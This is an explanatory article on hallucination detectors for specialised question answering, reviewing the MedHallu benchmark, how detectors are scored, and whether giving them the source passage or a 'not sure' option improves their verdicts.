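# Abstention and "not sure" options for detecting hallucinated answers in specialised question answering

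## What a hallucination detector does and how it is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting one fragment of text after another. This procedure does not guarantee truth, and models regularly produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One common safeguard is a hallucination detector, a model that reads a question and another system's answer and judges whether the answer is true or invented. Detectors are most needed in medicine, law and other specialised fields, where a wrong answer can do harm and few readers could spot it unaided.

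Detectors make mistakes too. Researchers often try to reduce these by giving the detector the relevant source text, or by letting it answer "not sure" instead of having to choose between yes and no. Whether either remedy works depends a good deal on how one defines a hallucination and scores the detector.

### What counts as a hallucinated answer

In the textbook account, aspirin reduces inflammation by disabling cyclooxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which are chemical messengers that drive inflammation. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,000 medical question-and-answer pairs for testing detectors, gives an example of a hallucinated answer in which aspirin blocks calcium channels in immune cells, which stops the release of histamine and directly suppresses T-cells. This mechanism is false, but calcium channels, histamine and T-cells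 are all real and play some part in immune responses, and the answer moves from cause to effect as a pharmacology textbook would.

A hallucinated answer is a plausible answer that is false or that the relevant evidence does not support. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) treats these two criteria as separate rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual correctness rule, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue. The rules usually agree. A correct answer with no added detail passes both, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail, fails both. They disagree when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference omits. For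 example, if the reference says only that aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase, an answer that correctly adds that the block is irreversible fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factual correctness rule.

The two rules differ enough to distort results. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness and compared the verdicts of seven language-model judges with those labels. For most combinations of judge and answering model, changing the judge's prompt from the faithfulness rule to the factual one improved agreement with the human labels, and false alarms made up a smaller share of the remaining error. They think faithfulness is often the right rule when a detector has a document to judge against. Still, a detection score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. MedHallu uses an even broader definition, and its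 list of hallucination types includes true statements that leave out what the question asked for, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" as an account of how penicillin treats strep throat.

### Judging an answer and giving one

A hallucination detector receives a question and someone else's answer, and only has to judge whether that answer is hallucinated. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) describes this as the usual test set-up. In MedHallu, the detector must reply with a single digit, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for factual. Detecting may require a different ability from answering, where the model has to produce the answer itself, because a model that knows the right answer may still fail to recognise a wrong one.

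Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models a set of invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that does not exist. At each stage of training, they tested whether a model could state the fact, and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. Models could verify a fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to state it faster than the ability to verify it. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. In a field where treatment guidelines change, a model with this flaw could recommend the current guideline when answering a question but approve the withdrawn one when used as a detector.

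Judging an answer is not always easier than giving one. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be as hard as they could make it, and found that as models grew more capable, their accuracy at judging answers rose faster than their accuracy at giving them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), however, found that on two tests of academic knowledge and mathematics, accuracy at judging was close to accuracy at answering, and smaller models were worse at judging. Most of the detectors in MedHallu are small models, so the second paper is probably the better guide to them.

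*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as the refusal to answer a query. A simple way to permit abstention is to include a "not sure" option in the prompt as an extra reply the model may choose. Both answerers and detectors can have this option, but the consequences differ. An answerer that replies "I don't know" leaves the user without an answer. If a detector replies "not sure", there is still an answer, but it hasn't been vetted, and somebody must decide whether to show it, withhold it or send it to a human expert.

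Results for a model trained to abstain do not carry over to a separate detector, or the reverse. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on the same open model, Qwen3-14B, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining, and separately trained a selector, in effect a detector, to decide which of the original model's answers to release. On a set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence, and errors among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the model itself produced no consistent gain. On a second set of questions, the selector still scored worse than a system that never answers.

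### Counting the mistakes

In this example, 30 of 100 answers are hallucinated. Ren and colleagues found a similar share when they checked 800 replies from real chatbot conversations and judged 31.4% of them hallucinated. The detector is meant to flag hallucinated answers, so "hallucinated" is the positive class and a "positive" is a flag. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
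|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answer | 24 true positives | 6 false negatives | 30 |
| Sound answer | 8 false positives | 62 true negatives | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 24 out of 32, or 75%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 24 out of 30, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.77 here. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall. A detector that flagged all 100 answers would have 100% recall but only 30% precision, giving an F1 of 0.46.

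A false negative is a hallucination that the detector misses. The answer then passes as fact, apparently approved by a checker, so a patient may take the wrong dose or a clinician may follow a treatment path that the evidence does not support. A false positive is a correct answer that the detector flags as a hallucination. The answer is then discarded, or a clinician has to verify it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that this kind of checking adds to clinicians' workload and takes attention away from patients. F1 gives both mistakes equal weight, which few hospitals would do.

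A detector with high precision can still miss most hallucinated answers. In MedHallu, Llama3-Med42-8B, a medically trained model, reached a precision of 0.829 but an F1 of only 0.416 when it had no source text to consult. These figures imply a recall of about 0.28, so most of its flags were correct, but it missed roughly seven in ten of the hallucinated answers.

Precision also changes with the mix of answers, even when the detector stays the same. For the detector in the table, precision rises to about 88% on a set where half the answers are hallucinated and drops to about 44% where only one in ten is. Precision measured on a benchmark therefore cannot be assumed to hold in a clinic. Two other rates do not depend on the mix. The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that the detector flags (8 of 70, or 11%), and the false-negative rate is the share of hallucinated answers that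 it misses (6 of 30, or 20%). Valjakka and colleagues report both to separate over-flagging from under-flagging.

Suppose the detector now has a "not sure" option and uses it on 20 of the 100 answers. Coverage, which MedHallu calls "Response %", is the share of items that get a definite verdict, here 80%. If 8 of the 80 verdicts are wrong, those 8 are confident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given when the detector could have abstained. "Confident" here does not refer to how sure the model sounded. Terven and colleagues divide errors by the number of answers actually given, which makes the error rate 10%, against 14% when the detector had to rule on everything. Coverage and error rate need to be read together, because a detector that is "not sure" about every answer makes no errors. Anyone computing precision and recall must also decide how to treat the 20 abstentions, and that choice alone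 can change the scores.

### Why specialised fields are harder

Hallucinations about everyday matters are often easy to spot. But Kim and colleagues argue that medical hallucinations tend to use the right vocabulary and follow apparently coherent reasoning, so only an expert reading closely would notice the error. Most patients can't, because they ask the model about things they don't know enough about to check the reply.

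Small changes of wording can also reverse an answer's meaning. One MedHallu question is whether a certain type of small liver tumour counts clinically as early cancer. The correct answer is that such tumours "were clinically demonstrated not to be early cancer". An invented version drops the "not" and gives the tumours' smaller size as the reason. It belongs to a group of answers that the models failed to detect as hallucinations. Another invented answer claims that certain blood markers help to distinguish two liver diseases, when the finding was that they do not. Pandit and colleagues grouped invented answers by meaning and found that the groups models failed to detect were closer to the true answer than the other groups, with an average similarity of 0.715 against 0.696. The difference is statistically significant but small, so closeness to the true answer can explain only part of why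 a hallucination is hard to detect.

*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations, reports that GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on had a hallucination rate of 74.0% for medical guidelines and 33.5% for legal cases. Web search reduced the medical rate to 48.8% but did not lower the legal one. Stronger models have since been released, and rates on questions chosen for their difficulty do not show how often models hallucinate in everyday use. Still, the gap between the medical and legal rates suggests that difficulty varies across specialised fields.

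Medical training seems to help models with medical tasks in general, but it may not help them detect hallucinations. In *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks made up largely of question answering, most medically trained models beat the general models they were built from. In MedHallu, when the detectors had no source text, the general models averaged an F1 of 0.533 and the medical ones 0.522. The models in the two studies differ in age and size, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence that answering questions and judging answers are separate skills.

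### Five views on making the verdicts reliable

Researchers disagree about how to make a detector's verdicts reliable. Some think a detector working from memory lacks the facts it needs, and would put the source passage in the prompt. Others think a forced choice between yes and no produces guesses, and would let the detector answer "not sure". Sceptics reply that models do not recognise when they should abstain, and will leave the option unused in many of the cases that call for it. Others blame tests and training that score a wrong answer no lower than a blank, which favours guessing. They argue that abstention has to earn some reward before models will use it well. Still others reject asking a model whether it is sure, and would instead measure its uncertainty, for instance by drawing several replies to the same question and checking whether they agree in meaning.

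## The view that detectors need the source text

One argument for putting the source passage in the prompt is that many questions in specialised fields depend on a single study. For example, one item in MedHallu asks whether visual loss from amblyopia, or lazy eye, is permanent. The false answer is that it is permanent unless treated early in childhood, which is close to what doctors long believed. The true answer comes from a study of older people who lost the sight of their good eye and then recovered some vision in the weak one. A detector relying only on what it learned in training could easily accept the false answer. If the prompt includes the study's abstract, the detector only has to check the answer against it.

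On this view, more training would not remove the problem, because no model stores every finding in the literature and the findings keep changing. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained on a revised fact still accepted the old version, whereas a hospital can replace an outdated guideline in the prompt on the day it changes. A detector working from memory may also make the same errors as the answerer, since both were probably trained on much the same text. A source passage also lets a human reviewer check the verdict against it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, argues that researchers should prioritise making every claim traceable to evidence over eliminating hallucination altogether.

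If detectors need the source text, they reply "not sure" mostly because the passage is missing. This fits the results in MedHallu, where GPT-4o chose "not sure" for about 66% of items without the passage and only 5% with it.

### Building MedHallu

MedHallu tests this view directly by having the same detectors judge answers with and without the source passage. The questions come from PubMedQA, a dataset based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. Each item has a question, a true answer taken from the abstract's conclusion, and a passage containing the rest of the abstract. Pandit and colleagues used all 1,000 expert-annotated items and added 9,000 chosen at random from a much larger set with machine-generated labels.

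To get a false answer for each question, they gave the question, the true answer and the passage to Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) The prompt listed several errors the model could make: misreading the question, leaving out essential information, blaming the wrong biological mechanism or fabricating evidence. It also included instructions to use technical language and avoid outlandish claims, on the grounds that "subtle inaccuracies are harder to detect". The false answer had to be within 10% of the true answer's length, so that length alone would not give it away.

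Each candidate then went to three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They saw the question with both answers, but no passage, and picked the answer that looked more accurate. A false answer that fooled one of them counted as easy, one that fooled two as medium, and one that fooled all three as hard. If it fooled none, it failed. (One part of the paper requires a majority to be fooled, but then the easy tier could not exist, and the implementation details confirm that one was enough.)

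A further check made sure that the false answer was not simply the true one in other words. For this, Pandit and colleagues used a natural language inference model, which estimates how strongly one statement implies another. They ran it in both directions and kept the lower score:

E(H, G) = min( NLI(H → G), NLI(G → H) )

Here H is the candidate and G is the true answer. A paraphrase and the original imply each other, so both scores are high and so is E. The researchers rejected candidates whose E reached 0.75. An incomplete answer gets through because the full answer implies the partial one, but not the reverse. Any other answer that differs in meaning from the true one also gets through, even if it is also true, so passing the check does not show that a candidate is false.

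Candidates that failed either check went through TextGrad, a tool that uses a model's written criticism to revise a text. GPT-4o mini identified what made the answer easy to spot, and Qwen2.5-14B generated a new version. After five failed attempts, the pipeline used the candidate most similar to the true answer and labelled it easy. If the candidates failed because they meant the same as the true answer, this fallback selects the one least likely to be false.

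Misread questions make up 76% of the finished set, and only 49 of the 10,000 false answers are labelled as fabricated evidence. But the labels can be loose. The amblyopia answer is labelled "incomplete information", though it directly contradicts the study. The categories are therefore not a reliable way to count the errors that a source passage could settle.

### The two conditions

The detection prompt tells the model that it is an assistant with extensive medical knowledge, describes the kinds of hallucination, and asks it to judge the answer to a given question. In one condition, the prompt also includes the abstract under the heading "World Knowledge". In the other, the model has only what it learned in training.

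The detector's prompt is to look for "a factual contradiction between the answer and the world knowledge". Without the passage, world knowledge can only mean what the model has memorised, so the task is to decide whether the answer is true. When the passage is included, the prompt is most naturally read as a request to check whether the answer agrees with it. With this wording, adding the passage gives the detector more information but also changes its task from something like the factual correctness rule to something closer to faithfulness.

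The detector must reply with a single digit, so most models also cannot work through the passage in writing before they answer. Pandit and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning first, among the techniques they lacked the resources to try.

### What the passage changed

F1 rose for 13 of the 14 detectors. The table gives nine of them. Its recall columns follow from the published precision and F1.

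| Detector | F1 without | F1 with | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.723 | 0.882 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.852 | 0.691 | 0.857 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.515 | 0.838 | 0.740 | 0.809 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.676 | 0.495 | 0.514 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
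| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 0.416 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.856 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical (medical) | 0.619 | 0.773 | 0.657 | 0.679 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 0.570 | 0.648 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.490 | 0.567 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With the passage, Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.734, almost the same as GPT-4o without it. The passage helped most on items where models scored lowest without it. On hard items, GPT-4o rose from 0.625 to 0.811 and Gemma-2-9B from 0.347 to 0.758, while on easy items GPT-4o rose from 0.844 to 0.947.

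The recall figures are the best evidence for this view. Without the passage, several detectors were fairly precise but missed most of the hallucinated answers. Llama3-Med42-8B flagged about 28% of them without the passage and 75% with it, while its precision barely changed. One would expect this result if false answers look plausible and the detector has no text to check them against.

The gains are less impressive for some of the smaller models. With the passage, Qwen2.5-3B caught 99% of hallucinated answers at a precision of 0.514. Half of the answers were probably hallucinated, since each question comes with one true and one false answer. In that case, a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, close to Qwen2.5-3B's F1 of 0.676. Its F1 without the passage was 0.606, and the rise probably came from flagging more answers, with little sign that it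 used the passage to tell true answers from false ones. Llama-3.1-8B had much better recall with the passage, but on the same assumption it also went from flagging about 10% of sound answers to about 24%. GPT-4o improved on both recall and false alarms.

OpenBioLLM-8B got worse by 0.060 with the passage, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that every model benefits. Its flags became a little more precise, but it flagged fewer of the hallucinated answers. In a smaller run on 1,000 questions, its average change was close to zero, so the safest reading is that this model makes little use of the passage.

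The paper also contains an error in its averages. It reports that the mean F1 of the general models, excluding GPT-4o, rose from 0.533 to 0.784. The nine rows in its table average 0.554 and 0.789, so the gain is 0.235, not 0.251. Pandit and colleagues gave the wrong figures in both their February 2025 preprint and the version published that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The correction is small and does not change the conclusion.

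The selection of the test items is a more serious worry. Most of the false answers were included because at least one model accepted them as true without seeing the passage. This makes the condition without the passage hard by design, and probably makes the gap between the two conditions wider than it would be for hallucinations in ordinary use. GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B helped select the answers and were also tested as detectors. With the passage, their F1 rose by 0.28 on average, against 0.20 for the other seven general models. That comparison is rough, since the other seven include the three smallest models as well as GPT-4o, which had the least room to improve. But GPT-4o's judgments were not used in the selection, so its gain of 0.140 may be a better guide to how much a passage helps a capable detector.

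### A passage that always fits

In MedHallu, the detector receives the abstract that the true answer came from. Pandit and colleagues describe it as containing the precise knowledge the question requires. The detector doesn't have to search for the abstract, which never comes from a different trial, an older guideline or a paper that reached the opposite conclusion.

A working system has to find its own passage, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program looks through a collection of documents and places the closest matches in the prompt. A close match can be relevant without containing the answer, as an example in the instructions that Pandit and colleagues wrote for Qwen2.5-14B unintentionally shows. The sample question is about the primary cause of type 1 diabetes. The sample passage describes the disease as usually appearing in children and young adults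 and being less common than type 2, but does not give the cause.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in *Sufficient Context*, a paper written largely at Google. They call a passage sufficient if it holds all the information needed to answer definitively, and they sorted several models' results by whether the passage was sufficient. Larger models, among them Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did very well with sufficient passages but often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the passage was insufficient. Smaller models often hallucinated or abstained even with sufficient passages.

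An insufficient passage can be worse than none. Gemma, one of Google's open models, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passage and 66.1% wrongly with an insufficient one, and it abstained much less when it had a passage. This is a problem for the view that abstention is a stopgap until evidence arrives, because poor evidence seems to suppress abstentions that would have been appropriate.

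These models were answering questions, and a detector with an insufficient passage is in a slightly different position. If it follows the faithfulness rule, it should flag a true answer that the passage doesn't support, which produces a false alarm. If it follows the factual correctness rule, it has to rely on knowledge from training, and the passage doesn't help. The MedHallu prompt does not specify which rule to follow. The choice seldom matters with PubMedQA's own abstracts, but it would matter constantly in a hospital.

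So the MedHallu results are best read as a measure of how well detectors work once retrieval has found the right passage. They support giving detectors that passage, but they don't show how much of the gain would remain if a search program had to choose it.

### Medical models as detectors

In MedHallu, the medical models scored lower than the general models, and the gap was wider when the models had the passage. On the corrected average, the medical models scored 0.522 to the general models' 0.554 without the passage, and 0.660 to 0.789 with it. This suggests that missing knowledge may not be the main problem, since medical training puts more of the relevant facts into a model.

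Pandit and colleagues suggest that medical models gained less because they already had the domain knowledge. This explanation doesn't fit their results well. Models with more knowledge should have started higher, but the medical models started slightly lower. Llama3-Med42-8B, a medical model, gained more than any other detector in the study. In two smaller runs, each on 1,000 questions, the medical models gained about 0.19 on average, slightly more than the general models' 0.17. Much of the shortfall in the main table is due to OpenBioLLM-8B and BioMistral-7B, which did poorly under both conditions.

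A fairer comparison is between models from the same family, such as Llama 3.1-8B and its medical version, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. Without the passage, the medical version scored 0.619, well ahead of the general version's 0.522. With the passage, it scored 0.773, slightly behind the general version's 0.797. Its precision was lower and its recall higher both times. Medical training seems to have made this model more likely to flag an answer, which helped when it had to rely on memory but not when it had the passage. One pair of models is too little evidence to be sure, but it suggests that the averages reflect which models were in each group more than the effect of medical training.

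Kim and colleagues found a much wider gap when models had to answer questions themselves. The median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) identifies the test as Med-HALT, a benchmark for medical hallucination, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 87.6%. It treats the result as direct evidence against the belief that specialised training lowers the risk of hallucination. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* suggests that narrow training can weaken the factual grounding a model gets from broad training.

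Erosion is possible, but the comparison does not establish it. The general group included some of the strongest commercial systems of 2025, while the medical group included models built on older and smaller base models. Showing erosion would require comparing each medical model with the model it was built from. When Warner and colleagues did this for medical question answering, most of the medical models did better. For a hospital choosing a detector, the practical lesson is that a medical label may not make up for a weaker underlying model.

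### Failures of reasoning

Kim and colleagues also provide the main evidence against attributing hallucination to missing facts. Physicians who examined the hallucinations that remained in models' responses attributed 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, and only a minority to gaps in knowledge. A model might list every event in a patient's history and still put the treatment before the symptom that prompted it.

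The physicians worked with case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Models received the details of a case and had to put its events in order, interpret the laboratory results, or propose possible diagnoses. The physicians then highlighted false statements, classified them and rated how dangerous each one was. One model misreported an irregular pulse among the findings from the emergency department. The model already had the record, so supplying it again would not have helped.

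This is good evidence that a model can have the source text and still go wrong, but weaker evidence about how often detectors fail because they lack a passage. When the prompt already contains the case, missing facts cause fewer errors, so reasoning errors make up a larger share. The physicians were also judging models that answered questions, rather than detectors. MedHallu's detectors started without the source text, and most improved a great deal when they got it. Both findings make sense if a passage prevents many errors caused by missing knowledge but leaves the reasoning errors. Even with the passage, GPT-4o missed about 13% of hallucinated answers.

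Kim and colleagues note that retrieval can be less effective when a model struggles to reconcile the retrieved text with what it already knows, which may explain why a passage sometimes helps less than expected. This could happen with the amblyopia question, where the passage contradicts an established belief. They also found that chain-of-thought prompting brought moderate but consistent gains for the newer models they tested. MedHallu's detectors could reply only with a digit, so they might have avoided some of the mistakes they made when given the passage if they had been able to reason in writing first.

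Expert reasoning in the prompt can help as well. *MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which has one "l" and is a different benchmark from MedHallu, uses health questions of the kind that the public asks. As detectors, the language models did much worse than medical experts and in some cases no better than laypeople. When the researchers added experts' reasoning to the prompt, every model improved, and GPT-4's macro-F1 rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. (Macro-F1 works out a separate F1 for each class and averages them, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everything.)

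That gain is hard to compare with MedHallu's because the questions, models and scoring all differ. It shows that a detector can benefit from guidance on how to reason about an answer, as well as from the facts. But writing that guidance takes a lot of expert work. An expert who has reasoned about a particular answer could usually judge it too, so the method is useful mainly if reasoning written for some answers helps with others.

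### MedHallu in 2026

The detectors in the original experiment are all old now. Newer results come from MedHELM, a suite of 37 medical benchmarks that includes a version of MedHallu. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) gives scores for nine models released by early 2025. The scores range from 0.80 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 0.85. They are the share of correct verdicts, so they are not directly comparable with the F1 scores above.

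AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, an entry in a Stanford database of AI measurements, covers 13 models and 2,000 items and marks the test as saturated, meaning that the leading models score so well that the test no longer separates them. Models have advanced a long way since these 13 were released, and there is little reason to think that the best current ones would find MedHallu difficult.

How to interpret the saturation depends on whether the detectors had the passage, and the scores suggest that they did. If half the answers were hallucinated, GPT-4o's results in the original experiment imply that about 88% of its verdicts were right with the passage and 73% without it. For GPT-4o mini, the figures are about 84% and 68%. Their MedHELM scores, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for GPT-4o mini, are much closer to the figures with the passage. If the detectors did have the passage, models have nearly mastered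 checking an answer against the right abstract, but judging from memory or search results may still be much harder.

PubMedQA itself remains harder for models. In its MedHELM version, models read an abstract and answer the research question with yes, no or maybe. The nine models got between 62% and 74% right, and AIMS's *MedHELM PubMedQA* does not mark the test as saturated. Some of the difference comes from the format, since a guess is more likely to succeed with two options than with three, and experts can disagree about what deserves a "maybe". But the two tests draw on the same collection of abstracts, and the models did clearly worse when they had to reach the conclusion themselves. A detector given a finished answer can search the passage for the claim it makes, while a model answering the question has to work out the conclusion from the results.

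## The view that detectors should be allowed to say "not sure"

Supporters of a "not sure" option think a forced choice between yes and no hides doubt that people need to know about. PubMedQA includes "maybe" among its answers because some studies do not settle their research question. A detector restricted to yes and no flags an answer that is slightly more likely to be false than true in the same way as one that is plainly false, so a clinician who sees the flag cannot tell which it is.

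Professional text raters have the same problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes "forced choice selection effects", which arise when a rater has to pick one option but considers more than one reasonable. If one rater answers "yes" because no other answer is defensible, and another does so after wavering between "yes" and "no", their recorded ratings are identical. To separate the two cases, a researcher would need to know how often people who choose "yes" would also have accepted "no", which forced ratings do not record. Raters could waver in this way over some MedHallu items, such as the true but incomplete answer "Penicillin kills bacteria".

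Supporters also point out that a "not sure" option is easy to add. It needs only an extra line in the prompt, and the model determines when to use it. Pandit and colleagues contrast it with three other ways of getting a model to abstain, which they object need complex supervision or a threshold fixed in advance. One trains the model with rewards for refusing questions it can't answer. Another, conformal abstention, uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. The third measures the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, and makes it abstain when that uncertainty is above some level.

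*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, advises people who use a language model as a grader to "give the LLM a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it lacks information. This is meant to stop the grader from inventing a judgement. The guide draws on the company's experience and doesn't report an experiment on this point.

### The option without the passage

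In MedHallu, Pandit and colleagues ran 13 detectors, ten general and three medical, with and without a "not sure" option. They did this once without the source passage and once with it. The table shows results for seven of the detectors without the passage. "Forced" means the detector had to answer yes or no.

| Detector | Coverage with option | F1 forced | F1 with option | Precision forced | Precision with option |
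|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 0.737 | 0.795 | 0.724 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.9% | 0.619 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5% | 0.553 | 0.693 | 0.737 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.4% | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.860 | 0.904 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical (medical) | 69.7% | 0.619 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.491 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 99.7% | 0.484 | 0.488 | 0.563 | 0.484 |

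With a "not sure" option, F1 rose for ten of the 13 detectors and precision rose for eight. Qwen2.5-7B is the strongest example in favour of the option, which cut the share of its flags that were wrong from about a quarter to about one in twenty. But it then gave a verdict on fewer than half the items. GPT-4o gave one on about a third, and Qwen2.5-14B on just over a quarter. The paper does not explain how it scored the items that a detector declined, so the higher F1 is hard to interpret.

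Pandit and colleagues report that the "not sure" option helped larger models more, with gains of 10–15% against 3–5% for smaller ones. Their figures don't fit this well. GPT-4o gained 0.058 in F1, while Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, gained 0.082. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a mid-sized model, gained the most, at 0.146. Size is a better guide to how often a model used the option, with larger models generally using it more. Coverage fell from 65.7% for Qwen2.5-3B to 47.5% for the 7B version and 27.9% for the 14B. Gemma-2 and the two GPT-4o models show the same pattern, but the two Llama models show the opposite.

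The precision gains reported for eight detectors are less certain than they appear. In the forced condition, F1 scores match the paper's main experiment for all 13 detectors, but precision differs for all 11 open models. For Qwen2.5-14B, precision is 0.691 in the main experiment and 0.765 in the forced condition. The F1 and precision columns therefore probably come from different runs. Compared with precision in the main experiment, the "not sure" option improved precision for six detectors instead of eight. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are the safest guide because their forced scores match the main experiment to within rounding.

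### Changed verdicts

The natural explanation for the gains is that a detector abstains on the hard cases and judges the rest as before. If so, a detector that hardly ever abstains should score almost the same with or without the option.

When GPT-4o mini was allowed to say "not sure", it still gave a verdict on 98.4% of items. Its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668, while its F1 rose. If half of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, as the previous section assumed, GPT-4o mini would have flagged about 324 when forced to choose, 250 of them correctly. Declining 16 answers and changing nothing else would have lowered its precision to 0.76 at worst. The published scores instead imply that it flagged about 490 answers. This raised its recall from about 50% to 66%, and so raised its F1, but it also flagged many more sound answers.

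With the passage, GPT-4o mini was offered the "not sure" option but gave a verdict on 100% of items, and its precision still fell from 0.820 to 0.777.

So offering a "not sure" option can change a detector's verdicts as well as which items it judges. Pandit and colleagues do not discuss this effect. They also print only the two-reply version of the prompt, so readers cannot see how they worded the third reply. A prompt with new wording but no extra reply would have shown how much of the shift came from the wording alone. Some of the shift may also be chance, since the models ran at a setting that allows a little randomness, but chance is unlikely to account for so many extra flags.

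This makes the results harder to interpret for the models that abstained often. GPT-4o's F1 without the passage may have risen because it declined to judge items it would have got wrong, because it judged the remaining items differently, or both. Separating these explanations would require comparing the two verdicts on each item that GPT-4o judged both times, which can't be done from the published totals.

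### The option with the passage

When the detectors had the source passage, they used the option much less.

| Detector | Coverage with option | F1 forced | F1 with option | Precision forced | Precision with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.883 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.0% | 0.852 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 0.839 | 0.886 | 0.850 | 0.916 |
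| GPT-4o mini | 100.0% | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.777 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.886 | 0.927 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical (medical) | 95.1% | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.561 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 99.4% | 0.424 | 0.402 | 0.555 | 0.589 |

Pandit and colleagues interpret the higher coverage as a sign of greater confidence, which fits the view that detectors are unsure mainly because they lack the facts. The benefit of the "not sure" option shrank too, with F1 rising for seven of the 13 detectors and falling for six. Precision also rose for seven, so the description of it in the paper's appendix as "generally improved" is too strong.

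GPT-4o did worse with both aids than with the passage alone, and its precision fell from 0.883 to 0.783. Declining 4.8% of items cannot alone explain the drop, because precision would have stayed at about 0.87 even if every declined item had been a correct flag. GPT-4o must also have flagged answers that it passed when it had only the passage. If half the answers were hallucinated, its false alarms rose from roughly 58 per 1,000 answers to more than 120. It also caught more of the hallucinated answers, about 93% instead of 87%. A hospital that mainly fears missed hallucinations might accept the extra false alarms, but the fall in precision is the opposite of the gain that Pandit and colleagues claim for the "not sure" option.

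The two larger Qwen models did better with both the passage and the "not sure" option. Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.619 with neither, 0.762 with the option alone, 0.852 with the passage alone and 0.888 with both. Most of the improvement came from the passage. Adding the option made the model's flags more reliable but left 13% of items without a verdict. Of the 13 detectors, all except OpenBioLLM-8B had a higher F1 with the passage alone than with the option alone, even though the passage alone left no item unjudged. Supplying the right passage, where possible, should therefore come first. The option is a possible addition, worth testing on the particular model.

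The paper's abstract says that the two aids together improved precision and F1 by "up to 38%". The closest figure in the paper's tables is the 0.381 by which the passage raised the F1 of Llama3-Med42-8B, a model that was not in the "not sure" experiment.

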